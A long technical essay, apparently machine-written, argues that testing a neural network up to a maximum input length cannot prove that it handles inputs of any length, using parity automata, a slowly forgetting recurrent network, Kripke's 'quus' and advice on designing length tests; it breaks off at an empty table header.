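# Why tests up to a maximum input length cannot show that a neural network handles inputs of any length

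## Networks that read sequences, and what "any length" means

Length generalisation means that a neural network gives correct outputs on inputs longer than those in its training data. Researchers mostly study it on small, exactly defined tasks, such as adding binary numbers or reversing a string, because they can compute the right answer at any length. They usually train a network on short sequences, test it on longer ones up to some maximum, and report the accuracy. If the accuracy stays high, they often conclude that the network has learned the algorithm for the task, which would make it correct on inputs of every length.

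In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) focused mainly on one task. They trained a network on all strings of 0s and 1s up to length 10, tested it up to length 10,000, and described the result as infinite generalisation. The greatest tested length, called the length bound N, was 500 in the first experiment and 10,000 in the second. The universal claim, that the network is correct on every input of every length, covers infinitely many inputs longer than either bound. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not strictly claim generalisation to arbitrary lengths, because they had not extracted and analysed the automata inside their networks.

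What would close that gap depends on the kind of machine and the exact claim made about it.

### Strings, parity and a two-state machine

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of symbols from it. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n over the alphabet {0, 1}. Every string is finite, so "any length" means any finite length, with no upper limit. A language is a set of strings, and a machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others.

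The parity task is to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The answer is yes for 1011 and no for 1001. Flipping any single symbol changes the answer, so a machine that doesn't read every position will get some strings wrong.

A finite automaton (DFA) solves the task with very little machinery. Such an automaton has a finite set of states, one of them the start state, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and incoming symbol. It reads the string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects according to the state in which it ends. For parity two states are enough:

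| Current state | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Answer if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| even (start) | even | odd | reject |
| odd | odd | even | accept |

On 1011 the machine moves to odd, stays there on the 0, goes back to even and finishes in odd, so it accepts. It is correct at every length because its state always matches the parity of the number of 1s read so far. The two match before the first symbol, when the count is zero and the state is even, and they continue to match because each symbol changes the state exactly when it changes the parity of the count. A condition that holds at the start and that every possible next symbol preserves is called an inductive invariant, and a proof based on one does not depend on the length of the string.

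### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent neural network reads a string in the same way, with a list of numbers in place of a named state. It starts from a fixed list h₀ and updates it once per symbol by a rule hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the symbol at step t. A second function turns the final list into an answer. The weights inside f are the same at every step, so the network can run on a string of any length. In the simplest version, the Elman network, the rule is hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b), where W and U are matrices of learned weights, b is a learned vector and tanh maps each number into the range between −1 and 1. Two later designs, the LSTM and the GRU, add gates, which are learned multipliers that control how much of the old state the network keeps at each step.

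A transformer, the design behind current large language models, has no running state of this kind. It turns each symbol into a vector, usually combined with information about the symbol's position, and passes all the vectors through a fixed number of layers. The central operation in a layer is attention. At position i, the layer computes a score for each position up to and including i, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. Some variants also include later positions. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the vector at the final position.

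A recurrent network must store everything it will need later in a state of constant size, while a transformer keeps one vector per position, so its memory grows with the input. But a transformer has the same number of layers for a string of a million symbols as for a string of ten, which makes parity awkward to compute. An attention head that gives all positions equal weight computes the share of 1s in the string, which is enough to decide whether 1s are in the majority. To decide parity, later layers must determine from that share whether the number of 1s is odd, and flipping one symbol in a string of length n changes the share by only 1/n.

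### Writing the claim down before testing it

The claim "the network has learned parity" is too loose to prove or refute. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a precise definition, under which a transformer computes parity if its output equals the parity of x for every length n and every string x of that length. Stated in full, such a claim about a trained network has five parts, which are given below for the universal claim about parity, next to what the test by Delétang and colleagues measured.

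| Part of the claim | Universal claim about parity | Test to length 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Target function | accept exactly when the number of 1s is odd | the same |
| Set of inputs | every string of 0s and 1s | a length drawn evenly from 41 to 500, then a sampled string of that length |
| Standard | no errors | average accuracy of at least 90%, in the best of ten runs |
| Arithmetic | for example 32-bit numbers, with a fixed order of operations | whatever the hardware did |
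| Limit on length | none | 500, chosen by the experimenters |

An error rate only makes sense relative to a distribution, and no distribution gives all finite strings the same probability. The probabilities of the different lengths must sum to 1, so nearly all of the probability in any distribution lies below some finite length. If length n has probability 1/2ⁿ, for example, strings longer than ten symbols have a total probability of less than a thousandth, and a network could fail on every one of them and still score above 99.9%. A claim that tolerates errors at every length should therefore bound the error rate separately at each length. Averaging over a range of lengths also hides failures. On a yes-or-no task, a network that was perfect up to length 408 and guessed on lengths 409 to 500 would average 90% in the test above, and so would count as a success.

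The standard should also say what counts as an answer. In most definitions, a network that outputs a probability accepts a string when the probability reaches one half. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), notes that some theorists also require the network to keep a minimum confidence in the right answer on every string. This matters for long inputs because, if confidence falls towards one half as strings grow, the network may make no errors in exact arithmetic but many once a computer rounds the numbers.

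Arithmetic is probably the part that authors most often leave out. Many theorems assume ideal real numbers, whose digits can hold unlimited information. Siegelmann and Sontag's classical result that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, depends on that assumption. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, examine a version of this construction that stores a stack of symbols in the digits of one number, and point out that a 32-bit number has room for only roughly fifteen zeros.

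Real hardware uses fixed precision, rounding every number to a set number of bits. Several compromises between fixed and unlimited precision have confusingly similar names. In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024), "finite precision" limits only the digits after the point and lets whole numbers grow without bound. Other papers let the number of bits grow slowly with the length of the input. Strobl and colleagues report one reason for this. If an attention head gives each of n positions an equal weight of 1/n, a constant number of bits rounds every weight down to zero once n is large enough. A claim should also specify the order of operations, because floating-point sums can change when the terms are added in a different order. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) therefore states its fixed-precision results for one deterministic order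 of evaluation.

### Fixed precision makes a recurrent network finite-state

Some claims about inputs of any length can be refuted without testing once the network's arithmetic is specified. Take a recurrent network whose state consists of D numbers of k bits each. The state is a pattern of kD bits, so it can take at most 2ᵏᴰ values. The update rule assigns a next pattern to each pattern and symbol, as an automaton's table does. The initial list h₀ is the start state, and the accepting states are the patterns for which the output function returns yes. The network is therefore a finite automaton with at most 2ᵏᴰ states, as Bergsträßer and colleagues note in a short proposition. This holds for any update rule, with or without gates, as long as the size of the state stays fixed.

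The network therefore cannot count without limit. The language aⁿbⁿ, for example, contains the strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. If the network is given more than 2ᵏᴰ runs of a's, each of a different length, at least two of them, of lengths i and j, must leave it in the same state. If i b's are then added to both runs, the network goes through identical states and gives the same answer to both strings. One of those answers is wrong, because aⁱbⁱ belongs to the language and aʲbⁱ does not. The claim that this network handles inputs of any length is therefore false for this language, regardless of its training or test scores.

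Weiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that LSTMs can count without bound, whereas GRUs and Elman networks with a squashing function cannot. The two results are compatible because Weiss and colleagues use a notion of finite precision that, as *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* describes it, does not limit whole numbers. An LSTM can then keep adding 1 to a memory cell, while a squashed state stays between −1 and 1. On a real machine, the LSTM's count is limited too. A counter in the common 32-bit floating-point format that goes up in steps of 1 stops at 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent the next whole number.

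A state of 100 numbers at 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰ possible patterns, a number with more than 960 digits, so by the repetition argument alone, a failure might not appear until inputs are too long for anyone to run. Trained networks tend to fail far sooner, for more ordinary reasons. The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100 was right up to n = 256. After that it began to reject aⁿbⁿ and to accept strings with one b too many. Its gates did not close or open completely, so each step up and each step down was slightly off (0.99 against 0.98, in the paper's illustration), and the small differences accumulated.

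This doesn't affect parity, which needs only two states. A fixed-precision recurrent network can compute parity at every length, so it makes sense to claim that a particular network does. Because the network has finitely many states, a finite set of tests could in principle settle the claim, but the test inputs would usually have to be too long to be practical.

A transformer's memory grows with its input, so the same argument does not apply directly. Bergsträßer and colleagues use a longer argument to reach a similar conclusion, that every fixed-precision transformer has an equivalent finite automaton. But the size of that automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the transformer.

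### A transformer can run out of positions

Press, Smith and Lewis observe in *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) that the functions in a transformer layer do not depend on the length of the input. Any limit on length comes from how the model represents positions. In one common scheme, the model learns a separate vector for each position and stores these vectors in a table. If the table has 2,048 rows, the symbol at position 2,049 has no vector, so the model cannot process an input that long. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and OPT, a similar model from Meta, both use learned vectors, and *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) gives this as the reason for their fixed context windows.

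For such a model, the claim "correct on every string" is false if a missing output counts as an error, and meaningless otherwise. It can be reworded accurately in two ways. One is to claim correctness on every string up to the maximum context. There are finitely many such strings, but with 2,048 positions there are more than 2²⁰⁴⁸, too many to check one by one. The other is to specify how the table continues, which defines a new network, and make the claim about that network.

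Adding rows in advance does not help much if training never uses them. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a one-layer model on sequences of 8 to 16 symbols to copy the symbol a fixed number of places before the last. The table included vectors for later positions, but they did not affect the training loss, so training could not fit them to the task. Accuracy fell from 100% within the training range to about 7% beyond it, where guessing gives 5%. Neither stretching the trained part of the table over the longer input nor reusing its last row solved the problem.

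With rotary encoding, attention scores depend on the distance between two positions instead of their absolute places, so the same model has an output at every length. But its accuracy still fell to 83% at length 48, because attention spreads over more competing positions as the input gets longer.

Strobl and colleagues give two reasons for wanting more than the bounded claim, even though every deployed system has a maximum input length. The maximum keeps growing (their example, from 2023, is GPT-4 Turbo with 128,000 tokens), and limits that theorists derive for unbounded lengths sometimes show up on quite short inputs. For example, transformers have failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. Fixing a maximum also creates a technical problem. Every language becomes finite, and a big enough lookup table recognises any finite language, so there is no longer a mathematical distinction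 between knowing a rule and having memorised its instances.

### Can represent it, learns it, has it

"Transformers can do parity" may mean any of three things. It may mean that some setting of the architecture's weights is correct at every length. It may mean that a given training procedure, with given data, arrives at such a setting, always or with some probability. Or it may mean that the weights of a particular trained network are such a setting. Only the last is a claim that a particular network handles inputs of any length, but people often cite evidence for the other two to support it.

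Kozachinskiy and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention that computes parity at every length, and they prove that no one-layer transformer does. For the proof, they count the positions in each string where a flip would change the answer, then average over all strings of length n. The average is n for parity, but for a one-layer transformer it grows no faster than √n times a power of log n, so from some length on the two functions must differ. A one-layer transformer therefore cannot have learned parity for every length, whatever its test score.

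A theorem that one set of weights works for every length is much stronger than a theorem that each length has some set of weights that works. A few published constructions let the weights or the position vectors depend on the input length n. For example, an earlier two-layer transformer for parity, by Chiang and Cholak, gives each position i the number i/n, which a model reading left to right cannot compute until the string has ended.

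Training may not find weights that solve a task, even when such weights exist. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that the transformers they trained on parity could not fit even the training data, which they interpreted as a failure of optimisation rather than expressive power. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers cannot learn parity on long enough inputs. The proof relies on properties that randomly initialised weights almost surely have, so it does not rule out a solution with weights set by hand.

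Recurrent networks can do much better here. In van Rossem and Saxe's experiments, every run fitted the training strings, but accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance to perfect only when there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough.

Failure in training also doesn't show that an architecture is incapable of a task. Delétang and colleagues got no better than 52% on parity from a transformer, which is close to chance, but they noted that they could not rule out weights that would solve a task on which training failed. They also reported the best of ten runs for each architecture, because they wanted to know whether it could learn the algorithm at all. That was reasonable for their question, but the best score is a poor guide to how an eleventh run would turn out.

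The LSTM that lost count after n = 256 shows how much the three can differ. Under the assumptions of Weiss and colleagues, the architecture can represent a perfect counter. Training found the counting mechanism, which was visible in the memory cells, but the trained network was still wrong on longer strings.

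## Why passing every test up to length N leaves the claim open

Weiss and colleagues found the fault in their counting LSTM because they tested it beyond n = 256. If they had stopped at 256, they would have recorded a perfect score for a network that could not count. A larger length limit would not remove this risk. For every N, some machine agrees with the target on every string up to length N but gives a wrong answer on a longer one, and no test that stops at N can distinguish that machine from the target.

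### A rival machine for every N

For parity, such a rival is easy to build. It answers correctly on strings of up to N symbols and reverses its answers on everything longer. To do this as a finite automaton, it has to keep track of how many symbols it has read, up to N, as well as whether the number of 1s is odd. With N = 100, its states are as follows:

| Symbols read so far | Number of states | Answer if the string ends here |
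|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | reject |
| 1 to 100 | 200 (an even and an odd state for each length) | accept if odd |
| more than 100 | 2 (even and odd) | accept if even |

This makes 203 states for N = 100, and 2N + 3 in general. No smaller automaton gives the same answers, because any two of these states lead to different results for some continuation of the string. The rival scores 100% on every possible test up to length 100 and 0% on every test of longer strings.

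This rival is only one of infinitely many. Another might give the wrong answer on a single string of length 101, or on strings longer than a million that end in 1. These rivals can also be simple to describe. The first is a parity program with one extra line that reverses the answer if the length exceeds N.

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, give this argument a general form. They consider a learner that receives the correct answer for every string up to length N, which is more than most testers have, and must name the function that produced the answers. If two candidate functions agree on all those strings, the learner cannot tell which is the true one, and whichever it picks will be wrong if the other is true.

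They also consider a more cautious learner, which may put off answering indefinitely but must be right when it answers. Such a learner can succeed on a class of functions only if, for each function in the class, some finite N rules out all the others. Chen and colleagues point out that this condition fails even for the class of finite languages, because adding one string of length N + 1 to any finite language gives another that fits the data equally well. The class of all finite automata fails too, since it contains both the two-state parity machine and its 203-state rival.

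In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved that a learner can identify every function in a very wide range of classes "in the limit", which means that from some length on it returns the right function and never changes its answer. This seems to contradict the point above, but the theorem doesn't specify what that length is. The learner goes through a fixed list of all the candidates and always returns the first one that fits the data so far, discarding wrong candidates as the strings get longer. If the right function were the 203-state rival and the list ran from small machines to large ones, the learner would settle on ordinary parity after a few short strings and keep that answer through length 100, exactly as it would if parity were the right function.

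The argument works only if the rival is a possible candidate. Someone who already knew that the machine had at most 50 states could rule out the 203-state rival without testing it. A later section covers the cases where a finite test is conclusive for that reason.

### A one-number network that slowly forgets

A reader may reasonably object that nobody trains a network to reverse its answers at length 101. The next example needs no such trick. It is a recurrent network whose whole state is one number h, which starts at 0. For each symbol x, either 0 or 1, it updates the number by the rule

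h′ = 0.999 × |h − x|

and at the end it answers "odd" if h is greater than 0.5 and "even" otherwise. The absolute value is easy to build from standard parts, since |h − x| is the sum of two ReLU units (a ReLU unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0), one for h − x and one for x − h.

If the factor were 1 instead of 0.999, this would be the two-state parity machine written in arithmetic. A 0 would leave h as it was, and a 1 would turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. With the factor 0.999 the network loses a tenth of a percent of h at every step. On the string 1011 it goes through these values:

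| Symbol | True parity | h | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd (1) | 0.999000 | 0.001000 |
| 0 | odd (1) | 0.998001 | 0.001999 |
| 1 | even (0) | 0.001997 | 0.001997 |
| 1 | odd (1) | 0.997005 | 0.002995 |

The error eₜ is the distance between hₜ and the true parity pₜ after t symbols (1 for odd, 0 for even). The number h stays between 0 and 1. When the next symbol x is 0, |h − x| equals h and the parity stays the same. When x is 1, |h − x| equals 1 − h and the parity changes from p to 1 − p. The distance to the correct value stays the same in both cases, so only the multiplication by 0.999 changes the error.

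That multiplication pulls h towards 0. If the new parity is even, the pull is in the right direction and the error shrinks to 0.999eₜ₋₁. If the new parity is odd, h goes from 1 − eₜ₋₁ to 0.999(1 − eₜ₋₁), which makes the error 0.999eₜ₋₁ + 0.001. One formula covers both cases:

eₜ = 0.999eₜ₋₁ + 0.001pₜ

Since pₜ is at most 1, it follows that 1 − eₜ is at least 0.999 × (1 − eₜ₋₁). The error starts at 0, so after t steps 1 − eₜ is at least 0.999ᵗ, and therefore

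eₜ ≤ 1 − 0.999ᵗ

The network answers correctly as long as its error is below 0.5. The bound guarantees this while 0.999ᵗ is above 0.5, and 0.999⁶⁹² is 0.5004, so the network is right on every string up to length 692.

The network fails at length 693 on a 1 followed by 692 zeros. After the first symbol h is 0.999, and each zero multiplies it by 0.999 again, so it ends at 0.999⁶⁹³, or 0.4999. The network then answers "even", although the string contains exactly one 1. It answers correctly for every other string of length 693, because the error in h reaches its bound only if the running parity is odd after every symbol. The next largest error is 0.4996, just below the 0.5 needed for a wrong answer. So one string fails out of 2⁶⁹³, a number with 209 digits. These figures hold for exact arithmetic, and the margins are wide enough that rounding to 32 bits does not change them.

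A network with factor r passes every test up to length N if rᴺ is greater than one half, so a factor close enough to 1 puts the first failure beyond any chosen length. With a factor of 0.9999, the network is right on every string up to length 6,931. With 0.99999, it is right up to length 69,314, so it would pass any test up to the 10,000 symbols that van Rossem and Saxe used. Unlike the 203-state machine, this network has no counter and no more parts than the correct network. It differs from the correct network only slightly, in one weight. The counting LSTM failed in much the same way.

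### What random strings would reveal

Few people would think of testing a network on a 1 followed by 692 zeros. The usual method is to draw random strings, in which each symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. How such a test would turn out follows from the formula for the error, which can be written out as a sum:

eₜ = 0.001 × (pₜ + 0.999pₜ₋₁ + 0.999²pₜ₋₂ + … + 0.999ᵗ⁻¹p₁)

The error is thus a weighted count of the steps at which the running parity was odd, with recent steps weighted more than early ones. In a random string, each new symbol flips the parity with probability one half, whatever came before, so p₁, p₂ and so on behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. The mean error is therefore half the maximum, or (1 − 0.999ᵗ)/2, which approaches the threshold of 0.5 as t grows but stays below it at every length. The variance of the error is 0.00000025 × (1 − 0.999²ᵗ)/(1 − 0.999²),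 so the standard deviation is about 0.011 on long strings. The shares in the last column of the table below come from the normal approximation, except the one at length 693, which comes from an exact count.

| String length | Mean error | Standard deviations below 0.5 | Share of random strings answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 693 | 0.250 | 26 | one string in 2⁶⁹³ |
| 2,000 | 0.432 | 6.1 | about 1 in 2 billion |
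| 3,000 | 0.475 | 2.2 | 1.3% |
| 4,000 | 0.491 | 0.8 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 0.49998 | 0.002 | about 50% |

At length 2,000, nearly three times the length at which the network first fails, a test on a million random strings would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding an error. (Hoeffding's inequality, which does not rely on the normal approximation, puts the share of wrong answers at that length below 1 in 100 million.) At length 10,000, the network is wrong on about half of all random strings, no better than guessing, and a handful of tests would reveal the errors.

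An experimenter who stopped at 2,000 symbols would probably report a perfect score at every length tested and might well extrapolate from it. They would see no sign of the failure in the accuracy curve, which is flat until somewhere past 2,000 and then falls to chance within a few thousand symbols. Yet the network fails on many strings of about 2,000 symbols. Adding about 127 zeros to the end of a typical random 2,000-symbol string with an odd number of 1s is enough to push h below the threshold. Random sampling almost never produces a string that ends in so many zeros.

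### The gap beyond N and the gap within N

A perfect score on random strings up to length 2,000 doesn't show what the network does on longer strings, or on the strings of up to 2,000 symbols that nobody tried. Reports of length tests tend to discuss only the longer strings, but the leaky network fails on some strings of each kind.

Exhaustive testing is realistic only for short strings. There are 2,047 binary strings of length up to 10, counting the empty one, and about 2.2 trillion of length up to 40, which would take 37 minutes to test at a billion strings per second. There are 2¹⁰¹ − 1 strings of length up to 100, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, and testing them all at the same rate would take about 80 trillion years.

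It is just as easy to build a rival that fails only on an untested string no longer than N. For any string w of length 100, a machine can compute parity correctly on every input except w. As an automaton, it needs 103 states: one for each of the 101 prefixes of w, from the empty string to w itself, and two ordinary parity states, which it enters as soon as the input departs from w. A million random strings of length 100 would include w with probability about 8 × 10⁻²⁵.

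A random sample justifies a weaker, statistical claim. If a million strings of length 100, drawn independently at random, all pass, then with 95% confidence the error rate on such strings is below about 3 in a million. This guarantee is useful when the inputs are random. But the network could still give wrong answers on nearly 4 × 10²⁴ strings of that length, and these may include inputs with a regular pattern.

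Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* qualifies this by noting that if a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing them all does prove it correct. Even with infinitely many inputs, a test proves the absence of bugs on the inputs it covers. In principle, then, testing could rule out bugs on every input up to length N, and in practice well-chosen test strings can make the untested inputs within that length less worrying. But however large N is, there are always longer inputs that the tests don't cover.

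### Kripke's "quus"

Concluding from tests up to length N that a network handles longer inputs raises the problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting unobserved cases to be like observed ones. The version closest to a length test comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), although Kripke uses it for a different purpose.

Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and is now asked for 68 + 57. The person answers 125, but a sceptic says the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" the person had always meant another function, "quus". *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the definition: x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and equals 5 otherwise. Verheggen summarises the argument in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*: the person has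 done only finitely many additions, and all of them are compatible with either function. Quus is related to addition as the 203-state machine is to parity, with 57 in place of the length bound.

One could reply that the person learned a procedure, not a list of examples: to add two heaps of marbles, put them together and count. Kripke answers, in a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Skepticism About Meaning 2*, that the person has also counted only finitely many heaps, and may have meant "quount" by "count". To quount a heap is to count it normally, unless it was formed by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more items, in which case the result is 5. Similarly, a researcher may look inside a network and report that its state flips at every 1. If that report summarises what the state did on the test strings, it too generalises from finitely many cases, and in the leaky network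 it would be slightly false.

Kripke's sceptic raises a different problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour, then asks which of those facts makes it true that they meant addition. The worry is that there may be no such fact, which is a stronger claim than that nobody can find it out. A length test doesn't raise this worry if the claim is stated properly, because the experimenter stipulates the target function, and the weights and the arithmetic together determine the network's answer on every string. It is therefore a fact that the leaky network doesn't compute parity, and the only problem is that tests up to length 692 cannot reveal it.

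Kripke's puzzle is more relevant if the claim is about a physical computer instead of a mathematically specified network. Kripke considers whether what a person means depends on how they are disposed to answer, including on sums they never encounter. The sceptic responds by redefining the deviant function to agree with addition on all numbers small enough for the person to be disposed to add them. A computer with limited memory and a limited working life also has a greatest length it could process, and its behaviour doesn't settle what it would output beyond that length. This is another reason to state the universal claim about the update rule and its arithmetic.

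The difference also affects whether one can appeal to simplicity. A common response to the sceptic is that addition is simpler than quus. Kripke rejects this response because simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses but cannot settle what they mean, which is the point in dispute. His objection does not apply to a length test, because "this network computes parity" and "this network reverses its answers after length 100" are both definite hypotheses. Someone judging a length test may therefore appeal to simplicity, if there is some reason to think that trained networks tend to be simple in the relevant way.

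### Confidence without proof

An obvious objection is that this argument would also rule out everyday induction. Nobody has proved that the next piece of bread will be nourishing, but it is still reasonable to eat it. Induction can justify confidence without proof, so a long run of passed tests should count as some evidence for the claim.

Passing every test up to length N rules out every hypothesis on which the network would have failed by then, and so raises the probability of all the others, including the claim that it handles inputs of any length. But it does not change the odds between the hypotheses that remain. "The network computes parity" and "the network computes parity only up to length N" predict exactly the same test results, so if the second seemed a tenth as likely as the first before the test, it still does afterwards. Any confidence that the network will stay correct on longer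 inputs has to come from prior reasons to think the surviving rivals improbable.

Suppose we know that the leaky network has the form h′ = r × |h − x|, with r an unknown value just below 1, and that it is correct on every string up to length 1,000. Then 1 − r must be smaller than about 0.00069. To be correct on every string up to length 10,000, the network would need 1 − r to be smaller than about 0.000069. If all values of 1 − r below 0.00069 are equally likely, the probability that the network is correct up to length 10,000 is only 10%. If instead each power of ten is equally likely, down to a smallest value of one in ten million, the probability is 74%. The test result is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about r. Both assumptions also rule out r being exactly 1, so the universal claim has probability zero however many tests the network passes.

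A better answer requires a reason to expect exact correctness, or at least an error that does not build up with length. The training objective provides no such reason. Van Rossem and Saxe remark that a network trained on short sequences "is not penalized for breaking after a certain length". A general tendency of training to favor simple solutions might provide one, and a later section looks at the evidence for that tendency. But simplicity alone would not rule out the leaky network, which is exactly as simple as the correct one except for the value of a weight. Trained networks also often fail in practice at lengths not far beyond those they were trained on.

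Looking inside the network is more promising. For a 1 followed by zeros, the leaky network's h falls from 0.999 at length 1 to 0.905 at length 100. Every answer up to that length is correct, but the distance from h to the threshold has shrunk steadily, by almost a fifth. A tester who recorded h as well as the answers could extrapolate this decline and would have good inductive grounds for expecting the network to fail near length 700. If h had stayed the same distance from the threshold up to length 100, that would have been some evidence that the network also handles longer inputs. A repaired version, which a later section proves correct, pulls h back towards 0 or 1 at each step so that errors cannot accumulate.

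Dijkstra drew a similar conclusion about computer programs. In a passage that the blogger egdaylight reproduces, he argues that sufficient confidence in a mechanism can come only from its internal structure, so programmers should ask which ways of structuring a program make that confidence possible. This is harder for trained networks, because nobody chose their structure for that purpose and researchers have to work out the structure after training.

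Van Rossem and Saxe base their case for infinite generalisation on more than the test up to length 10,000. They follow the network's internal vectors from one symbol to the next and treat two input strings as leading to the same state if they produce the same vector. Once every transition leads to a state already found, the network's behaviour is determined for strings of any length. This argument requires the vectors to be identical, not just close. On strings of up to ten symbols, the leaky network's h is always within 0.01 of either 0 or 1. Rounding h to 0 or 1 would give the two-state parity machine, which is correct at every length, even though the leaky network itself fails at length 693.

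## Designing length tests that can find failures

No length test can prove that a network handles inputs of any length, but one wrong answer disproves it, so a good test is one that a faulty network would probably fail. To build one, a tester chooses the training and test lengths, samples inputs separately at each length, adds structured inputs (with patterns that random sampling almost never produces), and then searches for more failures. The tester repeats this for networks trained from several random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the training data, and reports accuracy at each length.

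Work on a network called the Neural GPU showed that the structured inputs and the search are still necessary even when the random inputs are very long.

### The Neural GPU and the long carry

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced a network for tasks such as adding and multiplying long binary numbers. The network stores the whole input in a grid of numbers and repeatedly updates every cell from its neighbours. The number of updates equals the length of the input, so longer inputs get more computation. Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network on numbers of up to 20 bits and tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. They found no errors in addition or multiplication, even though they counted an answer as correct only if every bit was right. Technical limits kept them from testing much longer numbers.

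Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained many Neural GPUs and found that they correctly added random numbers much longer than those in training more than 99% of the time. But most of the networks failed when a carry had to pass through many digits.

In binary addition, a column with two 1s produces a carry, and a column with exactly one 1 passes an incoming carry on. Half of all columns in random sums have exactly one 1, so a carry travels through k further columns with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The networks typically failed on carries of more than 20 steps. A carry through 20 or more further columns occurs in about 1 in 50,000 random sums of 100-bit numbers and about 1 in 2,000 random sums of 2,000-bit numbers, so a test of a few hundred random sums would probably not include one at either length.

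In decimal addition, a column passes a carry on only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder from 1,121 different seeds and measured the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50%. That length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks. Nearly all the others reached at least 33, and the best reached 112. They estimated that if the distribution continued in the same way, finding a network that could carry through 1,000 digits would take about 200 million training runs.

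Networks trained on long carries usually handled carries of length 20 but not 30. Their training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry in training could be longer than that.

Price and colleagues' results show that a network can have this fault and still look almost perfect on long random inputs. They trained their own networks, so their results don't show that the ones Kaiser and Sutskever tested had it too.

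### Choosing the lengths

The training range should include every kind of step that the task requires. *NCPU* (2026) trained adders on numbers of up to K bits, with K from 2 to 6, and tested them on wider numbers. For K = 2, accuracy fell as the numbers got wider, but from K = 3 on the extra width made little difference. The paper suggests this is because three bits is the smallest width with a middle column, through which a carry can pass, but it did not test this directly. If so, the adders failed at K = 2 because their training data lacked a step that wider additions require.

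The test lengths should extend well past the training range, preferably until the network fails, because success just beyond that range is a poor guide to performance on longer inputs. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, gave networks a sequence of swaps among five people holding coloured balls and asked who held which ball at the end. Their main network was a transformer that applies the same layers once for each swap. After training on 2 to 10 swaps, a larger version placed all five balls correctly in 99.4% of examples with 11 to 19 swaps, but in only 35.1% with 20 to 40. With 40 to 80 swaps, even the strongest of these networks did little better than guessing.

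*Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2022) reports tests of ten LSTMs on balanced strings of opening and closing brackets. At each position, the network had to indicate which symbols could come next, so it had to keep track of how many brackets were open. The LSTMs were trained on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, every LSTM processed at least 99.8% of the strings without a mistake. On 100 strings of 1,000 symbols, none of the LSTMs processed a single string without a mistake. The first mistake came after about 917 symbols on average, so a test that stopped at 500 symbols could easily have missed the fault.

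Testing very long strings takes a lot of computation, so El-Naggar and colleagues also examined whether the loss on short validation strings could predict where a network would first fail. The loss explained about half of the variation in that failure point for LSTMs but less than a tenth for simpler recurrent networks with ReLU units, so a low loss on short strings cannot replace testing on long ones.

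Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, suspect that some generalisation benchmarks are too close to the training data and so measure only robustness to small changes. In their experiments on addition, accuracy was near its maximum within the range of training lengths and collapsed beyond it. Six remedies from the literature often changed the length at which accuracy collapsed, but none prevented the collapse.

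Many recent length tests involve state-space models. These are recurrent networks whose update is linear in the old state, which lets them process all positions of a training sequence in parallel. A common task is tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements. *Yggdrasil* (Santoni, 2026) uses it together with parity and three other tasks, and *PAR* (2026) uses a version in which each rearrangement swaps two objects. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (Fujii and Yamakita, 2026) tests an extension of the state-space model Mamba-3 on a version in which only neighbouring objects change places. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) covers parity and counting modulo 3.

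| Test | Longest training input | Longest test input | Ratio | Training runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
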